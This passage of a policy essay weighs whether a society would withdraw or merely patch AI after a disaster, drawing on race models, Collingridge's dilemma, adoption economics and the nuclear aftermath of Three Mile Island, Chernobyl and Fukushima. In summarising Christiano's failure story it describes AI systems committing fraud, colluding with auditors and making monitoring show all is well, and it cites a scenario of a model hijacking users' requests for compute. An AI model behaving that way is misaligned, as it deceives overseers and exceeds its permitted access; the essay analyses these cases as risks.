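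Ordinary liability, where a company pays compensation after the harm, is useless if nobody survives to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers hand over a large sum before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would lose the money if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not it caused harm. In Tan's equation, however, they lose it only if the AI proves unsafe. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still discourage some reckless deployment. Requiring the full amount is more realistic for disasters that people would survive.

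Even a large deposit may not deter a player who expects to lose everything by coming second. Tan's other remedy is a treaty that shares the prize. In the example, giving the follower 40% of it would have the same effect as the full penalty.

Tan accepts that a warning shot could help if it frightened governments into adopting such rules, so lc's argument about public anger could still be right. The model rules out only the possibility that a disaster would make the competitors more careful while the incentives stayed the same.

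### What the model assumes

Tan's conclusion follows from the model's assumptions by simple algebra, so it is only as convincing as they are. The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the first player waits. In the example, both players would prefer that nobody deployed the AGI, but the model doesn't include that option. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who model the choice before the race has begun. There, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two models differ mainly in whether the competitors can still agree to hold back.

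Another assumption is that a player who waits suffers the full disaster. Tan explains why this matters by comparing AGI with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides against a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. With AGI, Tan argues, waiting offers no protection, because a rival's mistake would be just as deadly as one's own.

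The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If companies or countries could do well from second place, as they often do with ordinary products, the pressure to go first would be much weaker. Tan assumes a disaster would harm both players equally, and leaves unequal losses for later research. Tan says adding more players would not change the basic result, because the disaster would still harm all of them.

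### AI that is already in service

The race model is about deploying new AI, so it is weak evidence about whether people would withdraw AI they already use. If a hospital's AI misreads scans, the hospital and its patients bear the harm, while a rival hospital without the AI bears none. Because the harm falls unequally, it doesn't cancel out as it does in the race model, and a warning shot that raises the hospital's estimate of the harm gives it a reason to stop using the AI. Malpractice law already works roughly as Tan's penalty would, by making the operator pay for harm that its competitors escape.

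The reasoning fits deployed AI better where many organisations share the damage. One of Tan's examples of a warning shot is a crash in which an autonomous trading agent sets off a worldwide rush to sell. A firm that gave up its own agent would lose the profits and still suffer in a crash caused by another firm's agent, so it might well keep using its own. But a financial regulator can order every firm in its market to stop at once, while no authority can do the same to the United States and China.

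Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) comes closer than the race model to describing AI that stays in service. In the story, AI systems fail as they gradually take over investment, manufacturing and defence. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, military drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine.

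People fix each of these problems fairly easily. They penalise the AI in training when a fraud comes to light, add more cameras and sensors, and have other AIs audit the auditors. These repairs stop the same failure from happening again, but people understand less and less of the system, including the parts that monitor it. For some time they could still shut down the new factories while experts worked out what was going on. They don't, because any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. The monitoring eventually fails in a way that nobody sees, and by then people are dead or powerless.

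In this story, each patch makes people more dependent on AI because it consists of more AI. Competition between countries then makes withdrawal too great a disadvantage, much as it drives the race in Tan's model. But the story is fiction, and Christiano did not present it as the most likely future. In it, AI is harder to make safe, and society handles AI more competently, than Christiano expected. Christiano also thought it quite likely that things would become chaotic much earlier, with AI committing fraud and theft everywhere. A public that had lived through that might be less patient with repairs.

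Several of these writers are pessimistic about waiting for a disaster but much less so about restraint in general. The LessWrong post with the eight criteria argues that governments should act now because a useful warning shot may never come. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement agrees, but also describes how a small disaster might lead to drastic action. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the September 11 attacks as a reason to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster in the same way. Such a ban would halt development, but the weaker AI that caused the disaster could remain in use.

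## The view that the answer depends on how far adoption has gone

Both of these views may be right, but at different stages of adoption. While few people rely on an AI system, switching it off disrupts little, and public anger or a company's caution may be enough to get it withdrawn after a failure. Once hospitals and power companies have organised their work around it, the same failure may lead only to repairs. On this view, the response to a warning shot depends on both the event and how much people would lose by giving up the AI at that moment.

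### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea dates back to at least 1980, when David Collingridge, a British scholar who studied how societies control technology, described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

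*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives two reasons for the delay and expense. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups that profit from it gather to defend it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that Collingridge called the result "entrenchment". They also explain his term "control cost", the cost of correcting a decision that proves mistaken. Collingridge found it highest for technologies such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which take years to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure.

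Most organisations that use AI have no comparable investment to write off. A firm can cancel a chatbot subscription quickly. Its control cost comes from what has changed since it subscribed, such as the staff it has let go and the manual procedures that nobody remembers.

Expecting a technology to be used more can also entrench it. In Collingridge's example, planners build extra power stations in case demand for electricity grows, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and demand grows. Similarly, a call centre that stops training new staff because it expects AI to answer most calls within two years could need the AI by then, whether or not the AI works well.

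In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. Developers release new versions quickly, nobody can easily see how the systems work, the same technology spreads across many industries, and failures can cascade between them. Because the systems are opaque, people learn about the harms later, when the technology's spread across industries has made it harder to act on that knowledge.

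### Early disasters and built-in models

In a comment under *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, Bensinger said the most helpful warning shot would be a huge accident caused by a narrow-purpose AI, 20, 30 or 40 years before general AI would otherwise arrive. It would mainly let serious technical people talk openly about frightening AI outcomes, and it might also delay general AI by about five years. Even then, Bensinger expected only modest improvements, and doubted that general AI was still 20 years away. If it wasn't, the best time for a warning shot had already passed by 2022.

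Bensinger wanted the accident to happen early so that people would have time to prepare for general AI, and the "timely" criterion in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* has the same purpose. Having time to prepare is different from having low dependence on AI, because an accident could happen decades before general AI but after every bank had built its fraud checks around narrow AI.

A huge accident is also less likely while dependence is low. Grid software can black out several states only if it controls their substations, and by then it is hard to give up. The exceptions are systems that can do great harm without being important to anyone's work, such as an experimental model that helps a terrorist. People would lose little by withdrawing one of those, provided that the developer still controlled every copy.

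*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous, from blocking individual users to shutting the model down. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. Other companies had not built much on either of these early models in so short a time. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will be less willing to pull a model once it is part of many other products. Customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators may press them to leave it running, and the pressure will grow as people use AI for more sensitive work.

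Tay and Galactica fit this account but are weak evidence for it. Both were public experiments that embarrassed their makers, who had little reason to keep them running anyway. A better test would be an equally serious fault in a model that thousands of businesses were paying for.

Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal suggest that the development and deployment of advanced AI may at some point become "essentially irreversible", and that people may be too happy with AI to notice.

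### Adopting something that may be hard to give up

Economists have modeled how fast a society should adopt a risky technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning. The best policy in the model is to adopt the new technology slowly, and to speed up only when enough time has passed without a disaster to make one unlikely.

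In this model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people discover many harms only by using the technology. If so, waiting teaches them little. Adoption produces both the evidence and the dependence, and the best policy depends on whether people can reverse adoption.

Gans's model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* in each period, and there is a probability μ that it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Full adoption in the first period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. If it is, and people can give it up, they do so. The expected payoff from full adoption is then

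b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is how much the second period counts compared with the first. The last term is the benefit of carrying on with AI that has proved safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is 10, the damage is 40 and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Someone who looked only at the first period would adopt AI if the probability of harm was below 25%. If people can withdraw AI later, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because they gain from what they learn. If they can't, it is the best choice only up to about 15%. Being able to withdraw AI is therefore a reason to adopt it faster. A society that adopts AI quickly because it assumes it can withdraw it later makes a serious mistake if it can't.

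Gans also notes that learning about the damage makes no difference if the benefit is larger than the damage, because people should then keep using AI even when they know for certain that it is harmful.

### A rule for choosing between withdrawal and patching

That comparison of benefit and damage suggests a simple rule for the aftermath of a warning shot. Withdrawal is better than patching when

(annual risk after patching − annual risk after withdrawal) × harm > annual loss from withdrawal

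The left side is how much more expected harm withdrawal would prevent each year than a patch would, and the right side is dependence per year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has caused a serious accident and that a second one could do $1 trillion of harm. Patching the system would leave a 4% chance of a second accident each year, while withdrawing it would remove the risk. Withdrawal would therefore prevent an expected $40 billion of harm a year, and whether to withdraw the system depends on what people would lose without it.

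| Annual value of the AI | Share the fallback can replace | Annual loss from withdrawal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | $10 billion | Withdraw |
| $400 billion | None | $400 billion | Patch |
| $400 billion | 80% | $80 billion | Patch |
| $400 billion | 95% | $20 billion | Withdraw |

The accident and the risk are the same in every row. When the AI is worth $400 billion a year, withdrawal becomes the better choice only once the fallback can replace more than 90% of that value. A fallback that covers most of the work may therefore not be enough to justify withdrawal. The quality of the patch matters just as much. If engineers could cut the remaining risk to 1%, withdrawal would prevent only $10 billion of harm a year, and patching would be the better choice even in the last row.

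People can also apply the rule to one use at a time. Suppose $385 billion of the AI's value comes from office work that carries almost no risk, and $15 billion comes from running power grids and water systems, which carries nearly all the risk. Taking the AI out of the grids and water systems would cost $15 billion a year and prevent almost $40 billion of harm. A society that depends heavily on AI could therefore still benefit from withdrawing it from its most dangerous uses. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly conclude that it may help to delay adopting a new technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

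The most dangerous uses may be the hardest to interrupt. *Deployment corrections* describes a scenario in which people misuse a model to run a campaign against a small country's government and to steal trade secrets. The company limits how much most customers can use the model, but exempts approved emergency services and energy companies because they can't safely do without it. The exemption makes sense when the danger comes from other users, but if the fault were in the model itself, the exempt customers would face the greatest risk.

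### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, but no one who makes the decision bears all of them. Suppose a company earns the full $10 billion a year in the table's first row and would have to pay for only a tenth of any disaster. For the company, withdrawal prevents $4 billion of expected losses and costs $10 billion, so it will prefer a patch, although society would be $30 billion a year better off without the AI. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms may adopt a dangerous technology too quickly for the same reason. Voters who have never used the AI might make the opposite mistake and demand its withdrawal after a disaster, because the losses from withdrawal would fall on its users.

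People will also disagree about the risk. Nobody can measure a 4% annual chance of a trillion-dollar accident by waiting to see how often one happens. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that when scientists discover a new way for an established technology to do harm, honest disagreement among them gets mixed up with arguments from people who have money at stake. It also cites research on fisheries, where political pressure tends to settle uncertainty about fish stocks in favour of catching more fish. High dependence makes this problem worse because supporters of withdrawal have to show a larger reduction in risk. In the example, they need to show that withdrawal would lower the annual risk by more than one percentage point if it would cost $10 billion a year, and by more than eight if it would cost $80 billion.

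The assumption that withdrawal removes all the risk is optimistic. If rival companies or other countries keep using similar AI, withdrawing one system might lower the risk only from 4% to 3%. That would prevent $10 billion of expected harm a year, just enough to cover the cost of withdrawal in the cheapest case. O'Brien and colleagues note that a cautious company's customers may move to a less cautious competitor, in which case the risk might not fall at all.

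Finally, how quickly people withdraw a system can matter as much as whether they do, because switching it off can itself do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the products that other companies have built on a model, and that in some industries people could die as a result. Suppose a sudden withdrawal in the table's last row did $60 billion of damage. Withdrawal is $20 billion a year better than patching in that row, so it would take three years to make up for the damage. A six-month phase-out might avoid most of the damage, but it would add $20 billion of expected harm from the AI in the meantime.

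### Why delay need not favour patching

In the table, withdrawal becomes harder to justify as AI becomes more useful because the example keeps the harm at $1 trillion while AI's value grows from $10 billion to $400 billion a year. But more capable AI in more important places could also do more damage. If the harm also grew forty-fold, withdrawal would prevent an expected $1.6 trillion of harm a year and cost $400 billion, the same four-to-one ratio as at the start. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage rises in proportion to a technology's capabilities, and they find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Adoption therefore protects AI from withdrawal only if dependence grows faster than the harm that withdrawal would prevent.

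Later failures may also be easier to understand. After an early accident, experts may not agree on what went wrong or whether the patch has worked. After several more, investigators might show that the same fault keeps coming back, which would strengthen the case for withdrawal. However, better understanding could also lead to a better patch, which would weaken that case.

The record of other technologies is more encouraging than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulation often starts late but catches up. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. As their number grew, it became easier to show that the pollution was serious, and engineers showed that they could reduce it at moderate cost. This is good evidence that people can control an entrenched technology by patching it late, but the cars stayed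 on the road, so it doesn't show that people can withdraw a technology that late.

The article is less hopeful about technologies that are hard to define, and it counts AI among them. The term "AI" covers so many different activities that a law against it could easily restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. A government that withdrew AI in a hurry might face most of the downsides of withdrawal without getting much of the benefit.

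Dependence can also fall. A business that could use only one company's model last year may have several good alternatives this year, and older models it knows to be reliable. Collingridge recommended keeping options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones, so that people could correct a mistake without losing everything. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require their customers to maintain fallbacks, especially in critical infrastructure. Fallbacks cost money in normal times, but they make withdrawal more realistic after an accident.

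Older models may share the fault, however. In another scenario from *Deployment corrections*, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same. Competition doesn't guarantee a real choice either. Collingridge warned that competitors can focus so much on improving one kind of technology that they stop exploring others. Businesses might then find it harder every year to do without AI, even as it gets easier to replace a particular model.

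### Questions of fact between the three views

One way to test these views is to look at past disasters involving technologies that people relied on. If a bad enough disaster forces withdrawal, we would expect societies to have sometimes given up such technologies even when losing them was very disruptive. If people normally fix technologies after a disaster, societies would have kept them. If the outcome depends on how far adoption has gone, the technologies that societies gave up would mostly be ones they could easily replace.

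The record of how AI has been treated so far is a shorter but more direct test of this view. If the view is correct, governments and companies are likely to have withdrawn little-used products for good, but kept widely used ones in service or soon restored them. Users also affect the outcome, since they may keep using a system that officials have condemned or abandon one that officials have not acted against.

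Withdrawal also depends on whether anyone has the means to carry it out. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that the developer runs and customers use over the internet, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even if a country could easily do without such a model and its voters wanted it withdrawn, copies would stay in use unless somebody had both the legal power and the technical ability to stop people from using them.

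## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power is the closest thing to a controlled test of the three views. The accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011) alarmed people worldwide, in countries that relied on reactors to very different degrees. If dependence decides what people give up, countries with little nuclear power should have closed their reactors and countries with a lot should have kept them. Italy and France fit this prediction well, but Japan does not.

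| Country and accident | Rough nuclear share of electricity beforehand | What closed | How fast | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Three Mile Island | 12% | The damaged reactor and its undamaged neighbour | At once | The neighbour restarted in 1985 |
| Sweden, Three Mile Island | 25% | Two of twelve reactors | 20 to 26 years | Parliament abandoned the phase-out in 2010 |
| Italy, Chernobyl | 4–5% | Every reactor | Within four years | Voters rejected a return in 2011 |
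| Germany, Fukushima | 22% | Every reactor | Days for the first, 12 years for the last | A delay of three and a half months for the last three |
| Japan, Fukushima | 25–30% | Every reactor | 14 months | 15 of 54 had restarted by July 2026 |
| France, Fukushima | 75% | Two of 58 reactors | Nine years | Parliament dropped a target for cutting nuclear power in 2023 |

### What went wrong at the three plants

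At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from one of the plant's two reactors. The control panel didn't show that the valve was open, and about half the core melted. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) estimates that people within 16 kilometres received about a twenty-fifth of a normal year's background radiation. No study had found any effect on their health. The same valve fault had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers had asked for a warning to go to all similar plants, but the request got lost in the bureaucracy.

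Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island. Operators broke several safety rules during a badly designed test. The reactor was a type that was unstable at low power, and it had no proper containment building. It exploded and burned for ten days. The authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in the first weeks and resettled another 200,000 later. Csereklyei reports up to 4,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer, nearly all of them survivable.

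At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the plant's power supply, and a 14-metre tsunami then destroyed its backup generators. The plant's defences allowed for a wave of 5.7 metres. Three reactors melted down and about 85,000 people had to leave the area, although the plant released less than a third as much radioactivity as Chernobyl.

In all three cases, nobody seriously doubted that a reactor had failed, so the harm was much easier to attribute than it might be for AI. The backlash, however, varied.

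### American utilities stopped building but kept their reactors

The post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* uses Three Mile Island as its main precedent for a shutdown of AI research. No American utility started building a new reactor for roughly 30 years after the accident. But the industry was already in trouble. Growth in electricity demand had collapsed after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates and inflation were high, and separate state and federal reviews slowed licensing. Worldwide, construction starts had already fallen sharply by 1977. Utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders after the accident, some of which would surely have been cancelled anyway.

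After the Three Mile Island accident, most American reactors already running stayed in service, with stricter rules and better training for operators. Utilities also finished dozens of reactors they had begun before the accident. The United States had about 70 working reactors in 1979 and more than 110 by 1990, and nuclear power's share of its electricity rose to about a fifth. Americans therefore became more dependent on nuclear power in the decade after their worst nuclear accident, a period people usually remember as the industry's collapse.

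The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident, and regulators kept it shut for six and a half years, until October 1985. Part of that time went on repairing corroded tubes that engineers discovered in its steam generators in 1981. The reactor then ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. In 2024 the owner announced plans to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft.

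### Sweden's promise and Italy's vote

Sweden's formal response went further than that of the United States. Its government called a referendum after Three Mile Island, and parliament then resolved to close every reactor by 2010. But the government also let utilities load fuel into new reactors and finish others, so nuclear power's share of electricity rose from about a quarter to about a half by the mid-1980s. Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that Sweden would not have held the referendum without the accident, but that short-term party interests explain it better than any real change in beliefs. Despite immense public pressure after Chernobyl, the governing coalition did not decide to speed up the closures. Most of the reactors were still running in 2010.

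A politician who promises to close a reactor in 30 years gets credit immediately, while someone else has to deal with the consequences. An announced withdrawal with a distant date should therefore count for little until shutdowns begin.

Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl. It had built four nuclear plants, one of which had stopped working before the accident, and together they supplied only 4% or 5% of its electricity. In November 1987 Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum on three fairly technical questions, such as whether to pay towns that accepted a plant. None was about closing the existing plants, but the government took the result as a sign that voters wanted them closed, and by 1990 all four had shut permanently. It also abandoned a large plant under construction.

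Italy replaced its nuclear power with oil, gas and imported electricity. Some of the imports came from French reactors, so Italians continued to use nuclear power after ending its production at home. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned to build new plants, but in a referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, more than 90% of voters opposed the plan. In 2025 another government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back.

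### Germany already had a law to copy

Germany depended on nuclear power much more than Italy did, with 17 reactors that supplied about 22% of its electricity in 2010. Its anti-nuclear movement dated from the 1970s and had helped create the Green party. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out with the power companies, and the agreement became law in 2002. Each reactor could produce a fixed amount of electricity and then had to close, which would have ended nuclear power in the early 2020s.

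In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by 12 years on average. Within days of the Fukushima accident a few months later, Merkel ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. An eighth was already out of service. That summer, parliament turned the suspension into a withdrawal by closing all eight permanently and setting closing dates for the other nine that ran to the end of 2022. The new timetable was close to the one in force before the 2010 extension.

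This is a good example of Birkland's point that disasters tend to revive existing proposals. When the accident happened, Germany had a finished plan, a party that had campaigned on the issue for 30 years, and an important state election two weeks away. Tsunamis were not a threat there, and there was no new evidence of a fault in the country's own reactors.

By 2022 Germany had only three reactors left, which supplied about 6% of its electricity. Russia had cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany, and the government let the three reactors run through the winter before closing them on 15 April 2023. Their closure during an energy crisis is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that dependence protects a technology, because the gradual phase-out had already reduced Germany's dependence on nuclear power. Germany might well have decided differently if all 17 reactors had still been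 running when Russia cut off the gas.

### How Japan came to have no reactors running

Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and it planned to build more. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident the ones that stopped did not start again, because the national government wanted new safety tests and local leaders withheld their consent. The last one went offline in May 2012, though no law or order had closed them all. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran for a little over a year from that July, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

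Japan's utilities replaced most of the lost output by running existing power stations harder on imported gas, oil and coal. Large users in the worst-affected regions had to cut their peak consumption by 15% in the summer of 2011, and offices turned down the lights and air conditioning. The government estimated the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion in 2013, then more than $30 billion.

Reactors have returned to service slowly. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026), 15 had restarted by July 2026, fifteen years after the accident. Another 18 were still suspended; they could in principle run but needed permission. The other 21 have closed permanently, so for them the suspension turned into withdrawal.

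Reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, restarted in January 2026 after nearly 14 years offline. It was the first restart by Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that the government wants to use Japan's existing reactors as much as possible, partly because it expects data centres for generative AI to need more electricity. Energy security is another motive. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* (Yamaguchi, 2026) connects the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart with a global oil crisis. *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) quotes an opposition leader who wanted "full use" of nuclear power as conflict in Iran pushed up energy bills.

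Restarting more reactors won't be easy. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake-safety data for its Hamaoka plant. Regulators said in July that the company had also tried to hide data from their investigation. In September its president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reported in November that reactor 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa would start more than a year late because Tepco was behind schedule on a required counterterrorism facility. Regulators found that a reactor at the Tsuruga plant stood above an active fault, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. Yamaguchi says that three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will run out of room for used fuel in about five years.

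Japan is nevertheless keeping its old reactors running. JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association, reports that six of the restarted reactors are more than 40 years old, including two at Takahama that are over 50. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) says that Japan has generated less electricity from gas every year since 2017, as reactors have returned and solar power has grown. Nuclear power still supplies less than a tenth of Japan's electricity, and the government's 2040 goal of about 20% is lower than the share before the accident.

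### France had too little to fall back on

France got about three quarters of its electricity from 58 reactors in 2010. Fossil fuels supplied only about a tenth, so France had far fewer alternative power stations than Japan, and its neighbours could not have exported enough electricity to replace the reactors' output. After Fukushima, the French authorities kept the reactors but inspected every one and ordered improvements, including extra emergency generators and a rapid-response team that could reach any plant within a day.

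There was still some backlash in France. François Hollande won the presidency in 2012 after promising to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to half by 2025, and parliament wrote that target into law in 2015. A later government moved the date to 2035, and in 2023 parliament dropped the target. The only reactors to close were the two at Fessenheim, the country's oldest, in 2020. By then President Emmanuel Macron's government was considering new reactors, and in 2022 Macron announced plans for at least six.

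### What research across countries can show

It is easy to find an explanation that fits a few countries. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) used a larger sample of 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. It tested whether countries began building less new nuclear capacity each year after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, or a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland, controlling for each country's energy consumption and the capacity it had begun building the year before.

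Neither Lucens nor Three Mile Island reduced construction worldwide, but Chernobyl did. In the 2013 version of the paper, Csereklyei estimates that annual new capacity would have been 82% higher in the affected period without Chernobyl. The estimate depends on the choice of model, and the underlying coefficient shrinks by a third if the model includes a general downward trend. The effect ended in China in 1995, India in 1999 and South Korea in 2005, but lasted until at least 2009 in Belgium, Canada and Germany. France also shows a lasting fall, but probably because it already had about as many reactors as it could use.

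Countries that had already built reactors were more likely to build more, which Csereklyei calls a lock-in effect. This supports the view that existing investment protects a technology after an accident.

The model estimates that Three Mile Island had a large and lasting effect in the United States, and adding interest rates and inflation hardly changed the estimate. This seems to contradict the argument that economic conditions had already finished off the industry. But the model treats every year from 1979 to 2009 as affected by the accident, so the estimate could include the effect of anything else that discouraged American utilities throughout those decades, such as cheap gas.

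The study's estimates of how long each accident's effect lasted have a more general problem. For every country, Csereklyei tried 30,504 combinations of possible lengths for the three accidents and kept the one that fitted best. With so many combinations, some will fit well by chance. One result is a lasting effect of the Lucens accident on China, which Csereklyei rightly considers implausible.

The study's biggest limitation for the question of withdrawal is that it measures the building of new reactors. Csereklyei considered studying closures instead but found that no country had decided to shut its running reactors immediately after Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Even Italy took a year and a half to hold its vote. The lack of immediate closures is itself fairly good evidence that people repair a technology and keep it, at least up to 2011. The data end before Fukushima, after which Germany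 shut working reactors within days.

### The cost in money and lives

Economists have tried to measure what Germany and Japan lost by giving up nuclear power. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha) uses hourly power plant data from 2010 to 2019 and a machine learning model that predicts each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. It compares the phase-out with a simulation in which the closed reactors kept running.

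Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables. The phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels raised the risk of death. The 2019 version of the study had put the cost at about $12 billion and additional deaths at about 1,100 a year. People still quote that death estimate, but it was published with the earlier, higher cost estimate.

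Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think Germany's phase-out worthwhile. A phase-out is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds the loss it causes. Csereklyei puts the calculated risk of an accident at no more than one in 100,000 per reactor per year, so closing ten reactors would remove a risk of at most one in 10,000 a year. To justify a loss of €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost at least €30 trillion, several times what Germany produces annually.

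Official risk estimates may be too optimistic, but the risk can also be estimated from the historical record. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 15,000 years, with three famous accidents, or one every 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, closing ten reactors removes a 1-in-500 risk of an accident each year, and an accident would have to cost €1.5 trillion to justify the closures. The Japanese government has put the cost of Fukushima at a little over ¥20 trillion, or less than €200 billion. The closures are therefore not justified on either risk estimate, although this rough calculation leaves out the benefit of producing less nuclear waste.

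Yet *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. One explanation Deschenes offers is that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, especially for people who remember Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. The cost also comes to only about €35 to €95 a year per resident. People still had electricity, so most users had no reason to connect the loss with the phase-out.

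In Japan, imported fuel made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, estimated both effects by comparing regions where prices rose by different amounts, partly because some utilities had relied more on nuclear power than others. The original 2019 paper estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which had a little over a quarter of Japan's population.

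The evacuation of the Fukushima area led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, and projections put the eventual deaths from radiation at 130. If the cities studied were typical of the whole country, higher electricity prices caused more deaths within four years than the accident did. That is a big assumption, since homes and winters vary widely across Japan. The estimate also attributes the price rises to the loss of nuclear power, although world fuel prices were high for other reasons as well. But it doesn't count deaths from the additional air pollution.

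Both studies suggest that withdrawal can do more harm than the accident that prompted it, but they don't show that people will avoid withdrawal for that reason. Germany finished its phase-out after the research appeared, and Japan was slow to restart its reactors despite the harm.

### Reliance, fallbacks and earlier opposition

Japan is the clearest evidence that dependence does not always prevent shutdown. It relied on nuclear power more than Germany did and more than twice as much as the United States did, yet it stopped every reactor. Sweden, whose nuclear share was similar to Germany's, promised to close its reactors but kept most of them.

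A defender of the rule could reply that nuclear power's share of electricity is the wrong measure of dependence because it ignores the fallback. Japan had plenty of other power stations and France did not, which explains the difference between them better than the shares do. But even with its fallback, Japan lost trillions of yen a year and probably thousands of lives. A test of the rule also has to use an estimate of the fallback made before the accident. Otherwise, a defender could decide afterwards that any country that closed its reactors can't have depended on them very much.

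Having a fallback seems to matter most when losing the technology would cause an immediate and obvious failure. If France had shut its reactors in 2011, it would have had blackouts. Japan and Germany faced higher bills, dirtier air and more imports. Most of this harm was gradual, and voters and governments put up with it even though it was large. A hospital that had to cancel operations after losing its AI system would be in a position like France's, while one that went back to slower and slightly less accurate methods would be closer to Germany's.

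Earlier opposition helps explain why Germany closed its reactors permanently, but it can't explain Japan's response, because the anti-nuclear movement there was much weaker and the government had been planning an expansion. Fukushima happened in Japan itself, though, and destroyed trust in the company and regulators who would have had to vouch for any repair. Three Mile Island was also a domestic accident, but it injured nobody, and American authorities could more easily persuade people that the remaining reactors were safe.

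Six countries are too few, and differ in too many ways, to prove any single explanation. The cases also aren't independent. Italians voted in 2011 with both Chernobyl and Fukushima in mind, and Germany could phase out its reactors more easily because its neighbours could supply it with electricity.

### Why AI may turn out differently

Nuclear reactors are large, easy to locate and run by a few companies. Four companies owned nearly all of Germany's reactors, and about ten owned Japan's. Far more organisations use AI, although many of them rent their models from a small number of developers. A government could order those developers to stop serving a model, much as Germany ordered its power companies to shut reactors, but the order would not disable copies that businesses had already downloaded.

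One source of electricity is also unusually easy to replace with another. A factory's machines work equally well on power from coal or uranium, and its workers need no new training when the source changes. A bank that withdrew an AI system might have to hire people, train them and redesign its procedures. Its fallback could therefore be much worse than Japan's, even if AI did a smaller share of the bank's work than reactors supplied of Japan's electricity.

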